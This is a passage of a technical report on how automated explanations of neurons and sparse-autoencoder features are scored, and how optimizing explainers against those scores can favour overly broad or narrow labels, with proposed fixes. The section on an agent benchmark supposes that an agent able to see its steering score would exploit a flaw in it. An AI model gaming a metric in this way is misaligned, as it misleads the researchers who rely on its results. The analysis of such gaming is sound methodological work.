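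When the candidates are similar in quality, noise accounts for more of the apparent gain. If quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 and noise stays at 0.05, the highest-scoring of eight candidates appears to be 0.08 better than average but is only 0.01 better. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, since similar explanations scored on the same passages tend to share errors.

### Refining explanations in a loop

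A refinement loop repeats the selection, starting each round from the results of the last. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses one for neurons that respond to several things. GPT-4o first describes the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits the description into single conditions. Clustering similar conditions leaves about five explanations per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and two or three in two other models. For each explanation, the loop runs for up to five rounds. In each round, an agent reads the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and the loop keeps the one with the highest simulated correlation.

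Refinement raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in all 12 layers tested, compared with the same pipeline without the loop, whose explanations had not been chosen by score. Liu and colleagues describe one validation split for scoring and no separate test set, so part of the gain is probably luck. Choi and colleagues measured the 0.04 drop after also selecting from a few dozen candidates with the same type of simulator.

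The examples suggest other possible problems. One Llama neuron activates on the names of American college towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. An explanation from Choi and colleagues' method lists such towns and mentions the nearby references to universities. One of NeuronScope's refined explanations is far broader, covering any town, city or populated place in the world, in any context or language. However, the neuron's other explanations are narrower, and the example doesn't show which step introduced the breadth.

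In another example, refinement added more emphasis than content. According to one explanation, a neuron that responds to code activates at the start of a comment line. According to the refined version, it activates "precisely" at the line's first character. Other refined explanations of the same neuron contain the phrases "heightened activation" and "maximally activated". Although nobody has tested this, such words might lead a simulator to predict fewer and higher activations, which could improve the correlation without giving the simulator any new information about the neuron.

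Liu and colleagues say that refinement makes explanations more precise, but their only measure of faithfulness is the score that the agent optimizes.

### Training an explainer on a reward

Training on a reward applies the most pressure of the methods so far, because it changes how the explainer describes every feature. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained explainers for SAE features of three models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each explainer receives a feature's direction, inserted into its own activations, and explains the feature without reading activating passages.

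The explainer first learns to imitate labels from Neuronpedia. For a new set of features, it then writes six candidate explanations each. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate, and He and colleagues run these through the model under study. The reward for explanation $e$ is the highest activation on any of the four:

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a_t$$

where $T_e$ is the set of four texts and $a_t$ is the feature's peak activation on text $t$. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the preferred example. The rejected one is normally the best candidate whose reward is at least 15% lower. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the explainer more likely to write explanations like the preferred one and less likely to write ones like the rejected one. He and colleagues run two rounds, collecting new candidates from the improved explainer before the second.

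This reward has nearly the opposite bias to detection. It measures whether the feature is active on text that fits the explanation, so it is related to precision. But it takes the maximum over four texts, so one success is enough. If each text had an independent 50% chance of activating the feature, at least one would do so 94% of the time. The reward also never uses real activating passages, so it does not measure recall. For a neuron that responds to all dogs, "beagles" could score as high as "dogs", or higher if beagles activate the neuron most strongly.

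Some of the main tests resemble the reward more than others. The table gives the gain from the first round of DPO for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | What counts as success | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | A new text written from the explanation reaches half of the feature's recorded maximum (share of 10 texts) | 26 |
| Input score | Five texts written from the explanation activate the feature more, on average, than five unrelated texts | 20.33 |
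| Output score | A judge uses the explanation to pick out text that the model wrote with the feature amplified, from three sets | 5 |

The two largest gains are on tests that overlap with the reward. He et al. used new features and different prompts, so the explainer could not succeed by memorization. But in both tests, as in training, a language model writes text from the explanation, and the result depends on the feature's activation.

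The input score is also easy to pass. Its prompt calls for low-activation texts that are "completely unrelated" to the explanation, and for this layer those texts had an average activation of 0.01, compared with 7.19 for the texts meant to activate the feature. With a baseline that low, an explanation can pass even if only one of its five matching texts activates the feature. The 20-point gain therefore shows that explanations more often led to text that activated the feature, but not that they identified the limits of what activates it.

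Generative accuracy is stricter because it counts all ten texts, and it penalizes broad explanations. Before DPO, one feature's explanation was "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the ten texts written from it activated the feature strongly. After two rounds of DPO, the explanation specified superscript tags, and all ten texts did. A detection test with random negatives could have given both explanations high scores, since HTML is uncommon in ordinary text.

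The best evidence of a real improvement comes from a test with human annotators. For each of 50 features, three annotators each chose which of two passages activated the feature. One passage activated it strongly, and the other was similar in meaning but left it inactive. With SAEExplainer's explanations, they chose correctly 43.67 times out of 50 on average, compared with 31 for Neuronpedia's default labels, 40.67 for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25 expected from guessing. The test does not use text written from the explanation, and it penalizes explanations that also fit the similar passage. The lead over Claude's labels is small for a test of this size, but the lead over the default labels, which the explainer was first trained to imitate, is large. Because the true examples were all strong activations, the test provides little information about recall on weaker ones.

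Another result is evidence against a drift toward generic labels. He and colleagues took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and counted how often the two explanations were still among the most similar. They were for 15.9% of those pairs with Neuronpedia's default labels and 3.7% with SAEExplainer's. However, distinct explanations are not necessarily correct, and making every explanation narrower would also reduce the overlap.

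Selection may be narrowing explanations too much. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues strengthened selection by raising the number of candidates from two to six to ten. With each increase, generative accuracy rose and the output score fell. They attribute the decline to selection for high activation, which "inherently narrows the semantic scope". This is close to what Goodhart's law predicts, since the measure nearest the reward improved while a more distant one got worse. However, the result comes from a single layer, and in repeated runs on another layer, output scores varied by about two points by chance.

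Some of the texts also activate features more strongly than any text in Neuronpedia's records. A feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles had a recorded maximum activation of about 3, but a text listing several such titles reached 12.44. This shows that the explanation describes a powerful trigger. He et al. also take it as confirmation that the explanation is right, but a text packed with triggers is unlike the text on which the feature normally fires.

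*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to explain a feature from its direction, but it filters the training labels instead of rewarding the output. A language model rates each Neuronpedia label for specificity, for how consistently the feature's strongest examples support it, and for whether those examples share a coherent pattern. Only labels that pass all three checks enter the training set, so the explainer has fewer vague labels to imitate. However, the filter checks labels only against activating examples, so it cannot detect most broad labels.

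Meng and colleagues test whether the new explanations agree with Neuronpedia's, not whether they predict activations. For the best-performing configuration, agreement was 52% on a random sample of features that passed the training filter and 56% on a sample that passed a stricter filter. An explanation that reproduces an overly broad reference label counts as a success. They acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness.

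### Choosing networks and dictionaries by score

Researchers can also change the network they are explaining. OpenAI reported higher explanation scores after training networks with different activation functions, and Bills and colleagues credit Gabriel Goh with suggesting a sparse one. A neuron that is rarely active may well be easier to describe. Random passages are also less likely to reveal that its explanation is too broad, so a higher score could have either cause.

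The same ambiguity affects SAEs. For Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.70 for SAEs with 16,000 features and 0.74 for those with 131,000. Their figures for how many features are active at once imply that an average feature is active on about 0.2% of tokens in the smaller SAEs and 0.03% in the larger ones. This difference could raise the score even if the explanations were no better. Suppose every explanation covers ten times as much text as its feature, and a typical feature is active on 0.5% of passages in the smaller SAE and 0.07% in the larger one. An error-free scorer would give balanced accuracies of 0.977 and 0.997. The explanations have 10% precision in both cases, but the larger SAE scores 0.02 higher, which is half the gap Paulo and colleagues observed.

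The passage frequencies here are invented, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. Larger SAEs may also have features that are easier to describe. Comparing precision on ordinary text would distinguish these two possibilities, but the published scores don't include that comparison.

Rare features can also drop out of the comparison. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of ten million tokens, about 30% of the features in the larger SAEs activated at most 200 times, compared with about 10% in the smaller ones. Explaining and scoring a feature requires 140 activating passages, so a larger SAE's average score probably leaves out more of its features.

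### Agents that search for features

AI agents can now carry out much of this research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or descriptions of clinical symptoms, and asked them to find the feature matching each one among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test passages, saw which features were active, and submitted one feature per concept.

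The benchmark scores each submission on hidden texts. Its activation score measures how well the feature separates texts that express the concept from unrelated texts and from similar texts that don't express it, such as English sentences about Portugal. Another score measures how strongly the feature responds compared with the rest of the dictionary, and the steering score measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model express the concept. The best agents scored 93 out of 100 for activation but only 31 for steering, while features chosen by experts scored 99 and 58.

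Some agents looked for false positives without being told to. Claude Opus 5 found a candidate feature for the concept "cat" that was active on sentences about cats, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The feature was active on both, so the agent concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. An agent optimizing only for a high score on cats and random text would have had no reason to run that check.

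Other errors came from misreading the evidence. For Portuguese, the same agent submitted a feature that was more active on its English control (4.50) than on its Portuguese sentence (3.81). GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for clinical documents instead of symptoms, after dismissing a strong response to a medical history that contained no symptoms. Several agents chose features that missed some ordinary Portuguese sentences. These are failures of accuracy. The agents could not exploit the scores, because the evaluation texts and results were hidden until after they submitted.

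The benchmark's steering score could be gamed, because it rewards text that expresses the concept and does not subtract points when the output becomes repetitive or incoherent. For real estate listings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected a feature that also responded to some other advertisements, while Kimi K3 accepted it for its better coverage, not to exploit the score. Kimi K3's choice steered the model more strongly but raised the share of degenerate outputs from 32.5% to 52.5%. An agent that could see its steering score would have a reason to make that choice every time, but Tan and colleagues don't report any measurement of gaming.

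### How far the evidence supports Goodhart's law

The clearest measured shift toward broader explanations is in Paulo and colleagues' tuning experiment, where the settings with higher detection scores produced more false positives but also improved recall. The shift came from the examples the explainer saw, not from selecting among explanations of the same feature.

Best-of-k sampling, distillation and refinement loops all favor explanations with high scores, and the score barely penalizes moderately broad explanations. A drift toward broader explanations is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Its size depends on how often the explainer produces a broad candidate that outscores an accurate one. If most candidates are wrong, as with the neuron for "ab", selection will mainly remove errors. The risk of drift grows as explainers improve and the remaining candidates differ mostly in breadth.

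Among OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations, score and accuracy were not correlated. Goodhart's law would also predict this, but the result is weak evidence because those scores span a narrow range.

The reward in SAEExplainer instead pushed explanations toward narrower descriptions, while human judgments of close cases suggest a substantial gain in accuracy. Optimization can therefore favor narrow explanations as well as broad ones, because it exploits whatever the score doesn't measure. For detection with random negatives, that is mostly precision, and for activation on generated text, it is mostly recall.

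A direct test would measure the precision and recall of explanations selected from one, five, 25 and 100 candidates, using text that was not used in the selection. Choi and colleagues plotted the simulation score against the number of candidates and found that it rises smoothly with diminishing returns, but nobody has published the matching curve for precision.

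## Changes to the scores that would penalize broad explanations

The label "stop" gets a near-perfect detection score for the feature that is active only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", because random passages seldom contain other uses of the word, such as "bus stop" or "stop sign". The most direct fix is to test explanations on passages that contain those uses. Researchers can also test them on representative text or on text that a language model writes from the explanation, or compare them with the feature's effect on the model's output. Most of these fixes introduce their own bias, usually toward narrow explanations.

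### Close negatives

Suppose that a share $h$ of the non-activating passages contain "stop" and the rest are random. A scorer using the label "stop" wrongly accepts all of the first group and almost none of the second, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \approx 1 - \frac{h}{2}$$

If one negative in five is close, the broad label scores 0.90, and the accurate explanation leads it by ten percentage points instead of less than half a point. That gap is large enough to detect despite ordinary sampling noise. But the broad label still beats the narrow one, "'stop' after 'don't'", which scores 0.75, even though the broad label has a far lower F1 on ordinary text. The two tie only at $h = 0.5$. Adding a few close negatives therefore helps the accurate explanation win but doesn't rank the inaccurate ones correctly.

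The harder problem is finding such passages for thousands of features. In 2024, EleutherAI tried to find them using each feature's neighbors, the dictionary features whose directions are most similar to its own. Large SAEs often split one concept among several features, so text that activates a neighbor is likely to resemble text that activates the feature. If an SAE has separate features for "don't stop" and "stop sign", passages about stop signs are good negatives for the "don't stop" feature.

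Neighboring features can also fire on the same passage. "Don't stop at the stop sign" activates both features, and a test that treats it as a negative because it activates the neighbor will mark a correct answer as wrong. If a share $m$ of the supposed negatives activate the feature, even a perfect explanation scores only $1 - m/2$. EleutherAI acknowledged that its approach did not fully account for this co-occurrence and kept the results out of its main findings. Checking the feature's own activation on each passage would identify the mislabeled ones so they could be removed. But if two features nearly always fire together, the remaining passages may be few and unusual.

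Paulo and colleagues still described neighbors as a "potential approach" in their later paper. They cited work in which a significant fraction of explanations failed to tell similar features apart.

Ma and colleagues search for close negative sentences by similarity, and report that these are more effective at falsifying explanations and expose biases in existing methods. They also change the explanations, using a structured format that breaks each one into components and a tree-based explainer that refines it over repeated rounds. They report that both changes improved the quality of the explanations.

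The list format works well with the negatives. An explainer limited to one short phrase can most easily cover both "don't stop" and "can't stop" by dropping the condition on the preceding word and writing "stop". An explainer that can list components can keep the condition and add the second case, which raises recall without lowering precision. But a long list can turn into a list of the examples the explainer saw, so explanations have to be scored on new passages.

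Close negatives can also be made by editing text that activates the feature. EleutherAI suggested replacing the activating tokens with synonyms that don't activate the feature, or having a language model rewrite the words around them. For example, changing "don't stop" to "the bus stop" gives a negative that differs only in the context the feature depends on. Each edited passage has to be run through the network again, because the feature may still be active on it. EleutherAI did not try having a model write counterexamples from scratch, but expected this to be hard because models are not consistently good at writing text that almost contains a concept.

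### The bias that close negatives bring

A score based on close negatives depends on how close they are. Suppose a feature fires on 95% of the passages that fit an explanation, and the researcher draws every negative from the other 5%. The scorer accepts all the negatives, so the explanation gets a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. An explanation that covers only 60% of the activating passages but excludes the negatives gets 0.80. Selecting for this score would favor the narrower explanation.

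A feature with many near neighbors also gets harder negatives than one with none, so a lower score doesn't mean that its explanation is worse. Similarity search may also introduce cues that separate the passages without help from the explanation, for example if the close negatives come from a different kind of source than the activating passages. Chen's control with shuffled explanations would reveal such a cue.

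Weighting can fix the dependence on difficulty if researchers record how common the close negatives are. Let $w$ be the share of all non-activating text that belongs to the pool of close negatives, and let $F_c$ and $F_o$ be the false positive rates inside and outside the pool. The overall rate is

$$F = wF_c + (1-w)F_o$$

For the label "stop", the pool could be every non-activating passage that contains the word, and a text search gives $w \approx 0.009$. The scorer accepts every passage in the pool and none outside it, so $F \approx 0.009$, which gives the correct precision of 0.10. This estimate needs only the text search and a few dozen close negatives, whereas random sampling would need thousands of passages.

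The estimate is reliable only if the search puts nearly all the text that the explanation wrongly covers into the pool, including text that fits the wording but doesn't resemble the activating passages. Even if the scorer rejects all of 100 random passages from outside the pool, $F_o$ could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. For a feature active on one passage in 1,000, the precision could then be as low as 2.5%.

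### Representative text

Sampling passages uniformly avoids the need to guess where an explanation will fail. It also requires a measure that works when the feature is rare. Besides correlation and F1, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The scorer gives each passage a degree of confidence. For each possible cutoff, the researcher computes the recall $R_i$ and precision $P_i$ of accepting every passage at or above it, then adds up the precisions, weighted by the gain in recall:

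$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

In the earlier AUC example, three activating passages had confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-activating ones had 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Recall rises by a third at each activating passage, where the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the AUPRC is 0.81, compared with an AUC of 0.78. If there were instead 1,000 non-activating passages at each of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the AUC would still be 0.78, but the AUPRC would fall to 0.33, because lowering the cutoff past 0.7 adds 1,000 false positives.

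AUPRC passes both label tests. It dropped for 99.5% of neurons when Oikarinen and colleagues added extra labels and for 95.6% when they removed half of the correct ones. On neurons with known concepts, it averaged 0.84, between the averages for F1 and correlation. Unlike F1, it doesn't require a cutoff for the scorer's confidence.

Scoring explanations on representative text is expensive. If a feature activates on one passage in 1,000, a uniform sample needs about 100,000 passages to include 100 that activate it. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with Llama 70B costs $588 for 100,000 features with 100 passages each. At that rate, the larger sample would cost about $6 per feature, or $588,000 for all of them. A feature ten times rarer would need ten times as many passages, which would cost about $59.

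Adding recorded activating passages and giving them less weight would not make false positives quicker to find. An explanation of this feature that is wrong about half of the text it covers still produces only one false positive per 1,000 passages.

Oikarinen and colleagues developed a weighted sampling method for image neurons that reduces this cost by using a cheap model to estimate which inputs fit the explanation. In the first version of their study, this sampling and a better way of combining ratings cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

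They also tried sampling by activation alone, for cases where no low-compute model is available. Although less accurate, this was still much better than uniform sampling. But the guess matters a great deal for detecting breadth, because false positives are inactive, like almost all other inputs, and sampling by activation alone doesn't favor them. For text, a small embedding model like the one Paulo and colleagues use for scoring could make the guess, although it would tend to miss explanations about grammar or spelling, which have little to do with a passage's topic.

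### Text written from the explanation

Another way to look for false positives is to have a language model write passages that fit the explanation, then check whether the feature fires when the network processes them. This takes little compute because a few short texts are enough to expose a very broad explanation. It also needs no scorer, which could misjudge whether the feature is active.

EleutherAI had a model write ten sentences for each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the sentences did not activate the feature. Either the model wrote poor examples or the explanations left out context that the feature requires. Detection with random negatives tends to miss such omissions.

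Tests on generated text have the opposite weakness, because they miss explanations that are too narrow. A model given the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" will write sentences containing "don't stop", all of which activate the feature. It will not write "can't stop", which also activates the feature, so the test doesn't show that the explanation covers only half of the activity. The table compares the tests on the three explanations, assuming that "stop" appears in the same mix of phrases in generated text as in ordinary text.

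| Test | Accurate | Broad: "stop" | Narrow: "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, random negatives | 1 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy, half of negatives close | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy, all negatives close | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AUPRC, uniform sample | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of generated texts that activate the feature | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |

Oikarinen and colleagues trace the weakness to the labels. These tests usually compare generated texts, labeled as containing the concept, with ordinary texts, labeled as not containing it. Some ordinary texts do contain it, so the labels are incomplete, and F1 would count the neuron's activity on those texts against the explanation. Researchers therefore choose measures that barely change when labels are missing, but these measures also barely change when an explanation actually misses half of the neuron's activity.

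One of these measures is the difference between the neuron's average activation on generated text and on ordinary text. Another, inverse AUC, is the chance that a generated text activates the neuron more than an ordinary one. When Oikarinen and colleagues doubled the number of labels, both measures dropped for more than 99% of neurons. When they removed half of the correct labels, the difference in average activation dropped for only 60% of neurons, and inverse AUC for only 53%.

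They suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on natural text, then combining the two into F1, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit of OpenAI's explanations. The narrow explanation above would then score 0.67 and the broad one 0.18, the same as on natural text. Alternatively, another model could label every passage, generated or natural. This would supply the missing labels, but it would again require running a scorer, which makes errors.

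### FADE's four measures

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine generated text with three other tests. Their framework gives each explanation four scores:

- Clarity compares the feature's activation on generated texts and on random natural ones. It is $|2\,\text{AUC} - 1|$, where AUC is the inverse AUC above.
- Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural passages, which a language model sorts by whether they express the concept.
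- Purity uses the same sorted passages and computes an average precision, treating the feature as a detector of the concept.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model produce the concept.

If a feature can only be on or off, clarity equals the share of generated texts that activate it minus the share of ordinary texts that do. For a rare feature, this is almost the same as the last row of the table.

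One of their examples is a real case like the "stop" label. A feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its explanation is "belt". Clarity is low because texts written about belts don't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity are both high. They use natural passages taken from the feature's strongest activations and from lower percentiles, and few of the inactive passages are likely to mention a belt.

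On such a sample, purity mainly detects narrow explanations rather than broad ones. It falls when the feature is strongly active on passages that don't fit the explanation, which is low recall in this report's terms. If half of the passages activate the feature, "stop" gets a purity above 0.99, while the narrower "'stop' after 'don't'" gets 0.50. On a uniform sample, purity would penalize both explanations.

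Puri and colleagues used FADE to evaluate the descriptions that Choi and colleagues' method produced for Llama 3.1 8B neurons. Among the 10% with the highest simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness were only slightly better than average, and purity was worse. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They attribute the difference to Choi and colleagues' explainer being trained for the simulation score.

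The result is good evidence that explanations with high simulation scores can still have serious faults. But these explanations are more likely to miss some activity than to be too broad, given how purity works. Puri and colleagues' comparison with their own descriptions is also uneven, because they used FADE to improve the prompts that produced those descriptions.

FADE also bears on whether larger SAEs have better explanations. Paulo and colleagues found that detection scores rose with the size of the SAE, which could be an effect of rarer features. On SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, FADE's measures moved the other way:

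| Descriptions | Features in SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The largest drops are in clarity, the measure most sensitive to breadth. Puri and colleagues suspect that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, so the explainer struggles to state exactly which part a feature covers. If explainers keep writing "belt" while features narrow to "under someone's belt", the problem will show up in clarity scores but not in detection scores. The two studies used different models and SAEs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

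FADE's tests on natural text may not penalize vague explanations. The judge rates each passage as not expressing, partially expressing or clearly expressing the concept, and the scores leave out the partial cases. An explanation vague enough to make many passages borderline would therefore score only slightly lower. When GPT-4o rated passages for Neuronpedia's labels, it rated 56% of those with any sign of the concept as partial. Other models agreed with GPT-4o least on these passages, and GPT-4o mini, the usual judge in FADE, gave the same rating for only 45% of them.

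### Effects on the model's output

A feature can also have a simple effect even when no short phrase describes what activates it. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia that activates on assorted function words and punctuation marks but raises the probability of "she", "her" and similar words. The best explanation is that it promotes gendered pronouns. To use that explanation in a detection test, a scorer would have to work out where Pythia is about to predict such a pronoun.

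Intervention scoring, from Paulo and colleagues, tests this kind of explanation. The model writes one continuation of a prompt normally and another with the feature's activation changed. A scorer reads each continuation and computes the probability of the explanation $z$. The score is the average increase in log probability:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

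If the explanation is 20 times as probable after the changed text, the score for that prompt is $\ln 20$, or about 3. An explanation that is true of any text scores 0 because it is equally probable in both cases. A very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word, which would be easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the intervention.

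On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, explanations of trained features scored higher than both explanations of features from a random SAE and randomly assigned explanations. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature with a detection score of only 0.6 makes the model produce words about reputation, so its low score is due more to the wrong kind of test than to a lack of meaning.

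These results concern a unit's effect on the model's output, so they don't fix the measurement of precision. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish between the function that maps an input to a unit's activation and the function that maps that activation to the model's output. Precision is about the first function. If amplifying the "don't stop" feature made a model write about perseverance, that would support a description of the feature's effect, but it wouldn't show whether the feature is active on "bus stop". Huang and colleagues likewise used interchange interventions to test what neurons do, not when they fire. Oikarinen and colleagues consider both functions equally important and suggest that a complete account may need a separate explanation for each.

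*Enhancing automated interpretability with output-centric feature descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) uses information about a feature's output when writing its description. Puri and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that descriptions based only on the text that most strongly activates a feature often fail to capture the feature's influence, and that adding information about the feature's output makes descriptions more accurate and improves their results on causal tests.

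FADE evaluates some descriptions generated from the tokens that a feature's direction promotes, without information about what activates it. These descriptions had the highest faithfulness, at 0.29 compared with 0.21 for descriptions based on activating text, but their clarity was lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.57.

Faithfulness measures how much changing a feature increases the share of outputs that express the concept. It takes the largest increase over several changes to the feature and divides it by the largest increase possible. It probably favors broad explanations slightly, since a judge will find "sports" in more outputs than "tight ends". It also doesn't check that the outputs are still grammatical, and it cannot credit a neuron for suppressing a concept.

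### Penalties on length

Paulo and colleagues point out that current scores ignore the length of an explanation. They believe shorter explanations are generally more useful and plan to include length in future measures. A length penalty would discourage explainers from adding padding, such as the phrase "often in a formal or descriptive tone" in the linking-verb explanation, and from listing every example they are given.

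However, adding a length penalty to a detection score with random negatives would make the bias toward breadth worse. The broad explanation, "stop", is one word, and the accurate one, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'", is five. The accurate explanation leads by 0.0045 in balanced accuracy, so a penalty of just over 0.001 per word would put the broad one ahead. On F1, the lead is 0.82, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.2 per word.

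One way to set the penalty comes from information theory. An explanation is worth its length if it saves more bits in describing the feature's activity than it takes to write. Among 100,000 passages, 100 activate the "stop" feature. Listing which ones takes about 1,141 bits with no explanation, 620 with the narrow one, 469 with the broad one and none with the accurate one. If each word takes ten bits to write, the accurate explanation's four extra words add 40 bits but save the 469 that the broad one leaves. A penalty of this size is too small to reward dropping a condition that matters, but large enough to reward removing words that don't help a reader predict anything. The broad explanation still scores better than the narrow one, because knowing that a passage contains "stop" rules out 99% of the text.

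### Scores without explanations

Paulo and Belrose avoid the problem of wording by leaving out the explanation. Their task is to pick the odd one out of five passages, four of which activate the same feature, so it involves no explainer that could be tuned or label that could be broad or vague.

The method does not test whether a published label is right. The judge can easily find the odd passage for the "don't stop" feature even if the feature is labeled "stop". Success may not even show that the judge has understood the feature, because a random fifth passage will rarely contain "stop", and the judge can pick it out by the missing word. If the fifth passage contained "bus stop", the judge would have to find the actual pattern. Close negatives are therefore useful for testing features as well as explanations.

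### Optimizing the repaired scores

A fixed set of close negatives is easy to overfit. If the set contains examples of "bus stop" and "stop sign", an explainer can raise its score with the explanation "'stop', except in 'bus stop' and 'stop sign'", which still wrongly covers "stop it" and "stop by". New negatives from the same search would expose some of these errors, but negatives searched for specifically to test each new explanation are harder to overfit.

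Researchers have begun to build such searches. SAGE, an agent by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), proposes several explanations for each feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for counterexamples to claims that certain features represent reasoning. But a thorough search will find a counterexample to almost any explanation. A score that counts only whether one exists would reward extremely cautious explanations, so it must also account for how common the counterexamples are in ordinary text.

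SAEExplainer has already used generated text as a training reward, and stronger selection there seemed to make explanations too narrow. Adding recall on natural text would remove the incentive to describe only one trigger and guard against associations that the explainer and the writer share. For example, if a "don't stop" feature were wrongly explained as "classic rock anthems", a model writing from that explanation might mention "Don't Stop Believin'" and "Don't Stop Me Now" often enough to activate the feature. The explanation would score well on generated text, but its recall on natural text would be low because most natural passages that activate the feature have nothing to do with rock music.

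Correlation on representative text should be the most reliable score, because with an error-free scorer only an accurate explanation can reach the maximum. But real scorers make mistakes, and wrongly accepting just 0.9% of random passages lowers the correlation for the accurate explanation of the "stop" feature to 0.31. The narrow explanation, which misses half of the activity, gets 0.71 if it is simple enough that the scorer makes no such mistakes, so selecting by score would favor it. To prevent this, a scorer's false positive rate has to be well below the share of text that activates the feature, which for many dictionary features means fewer than one mistake in 10,000 passages.
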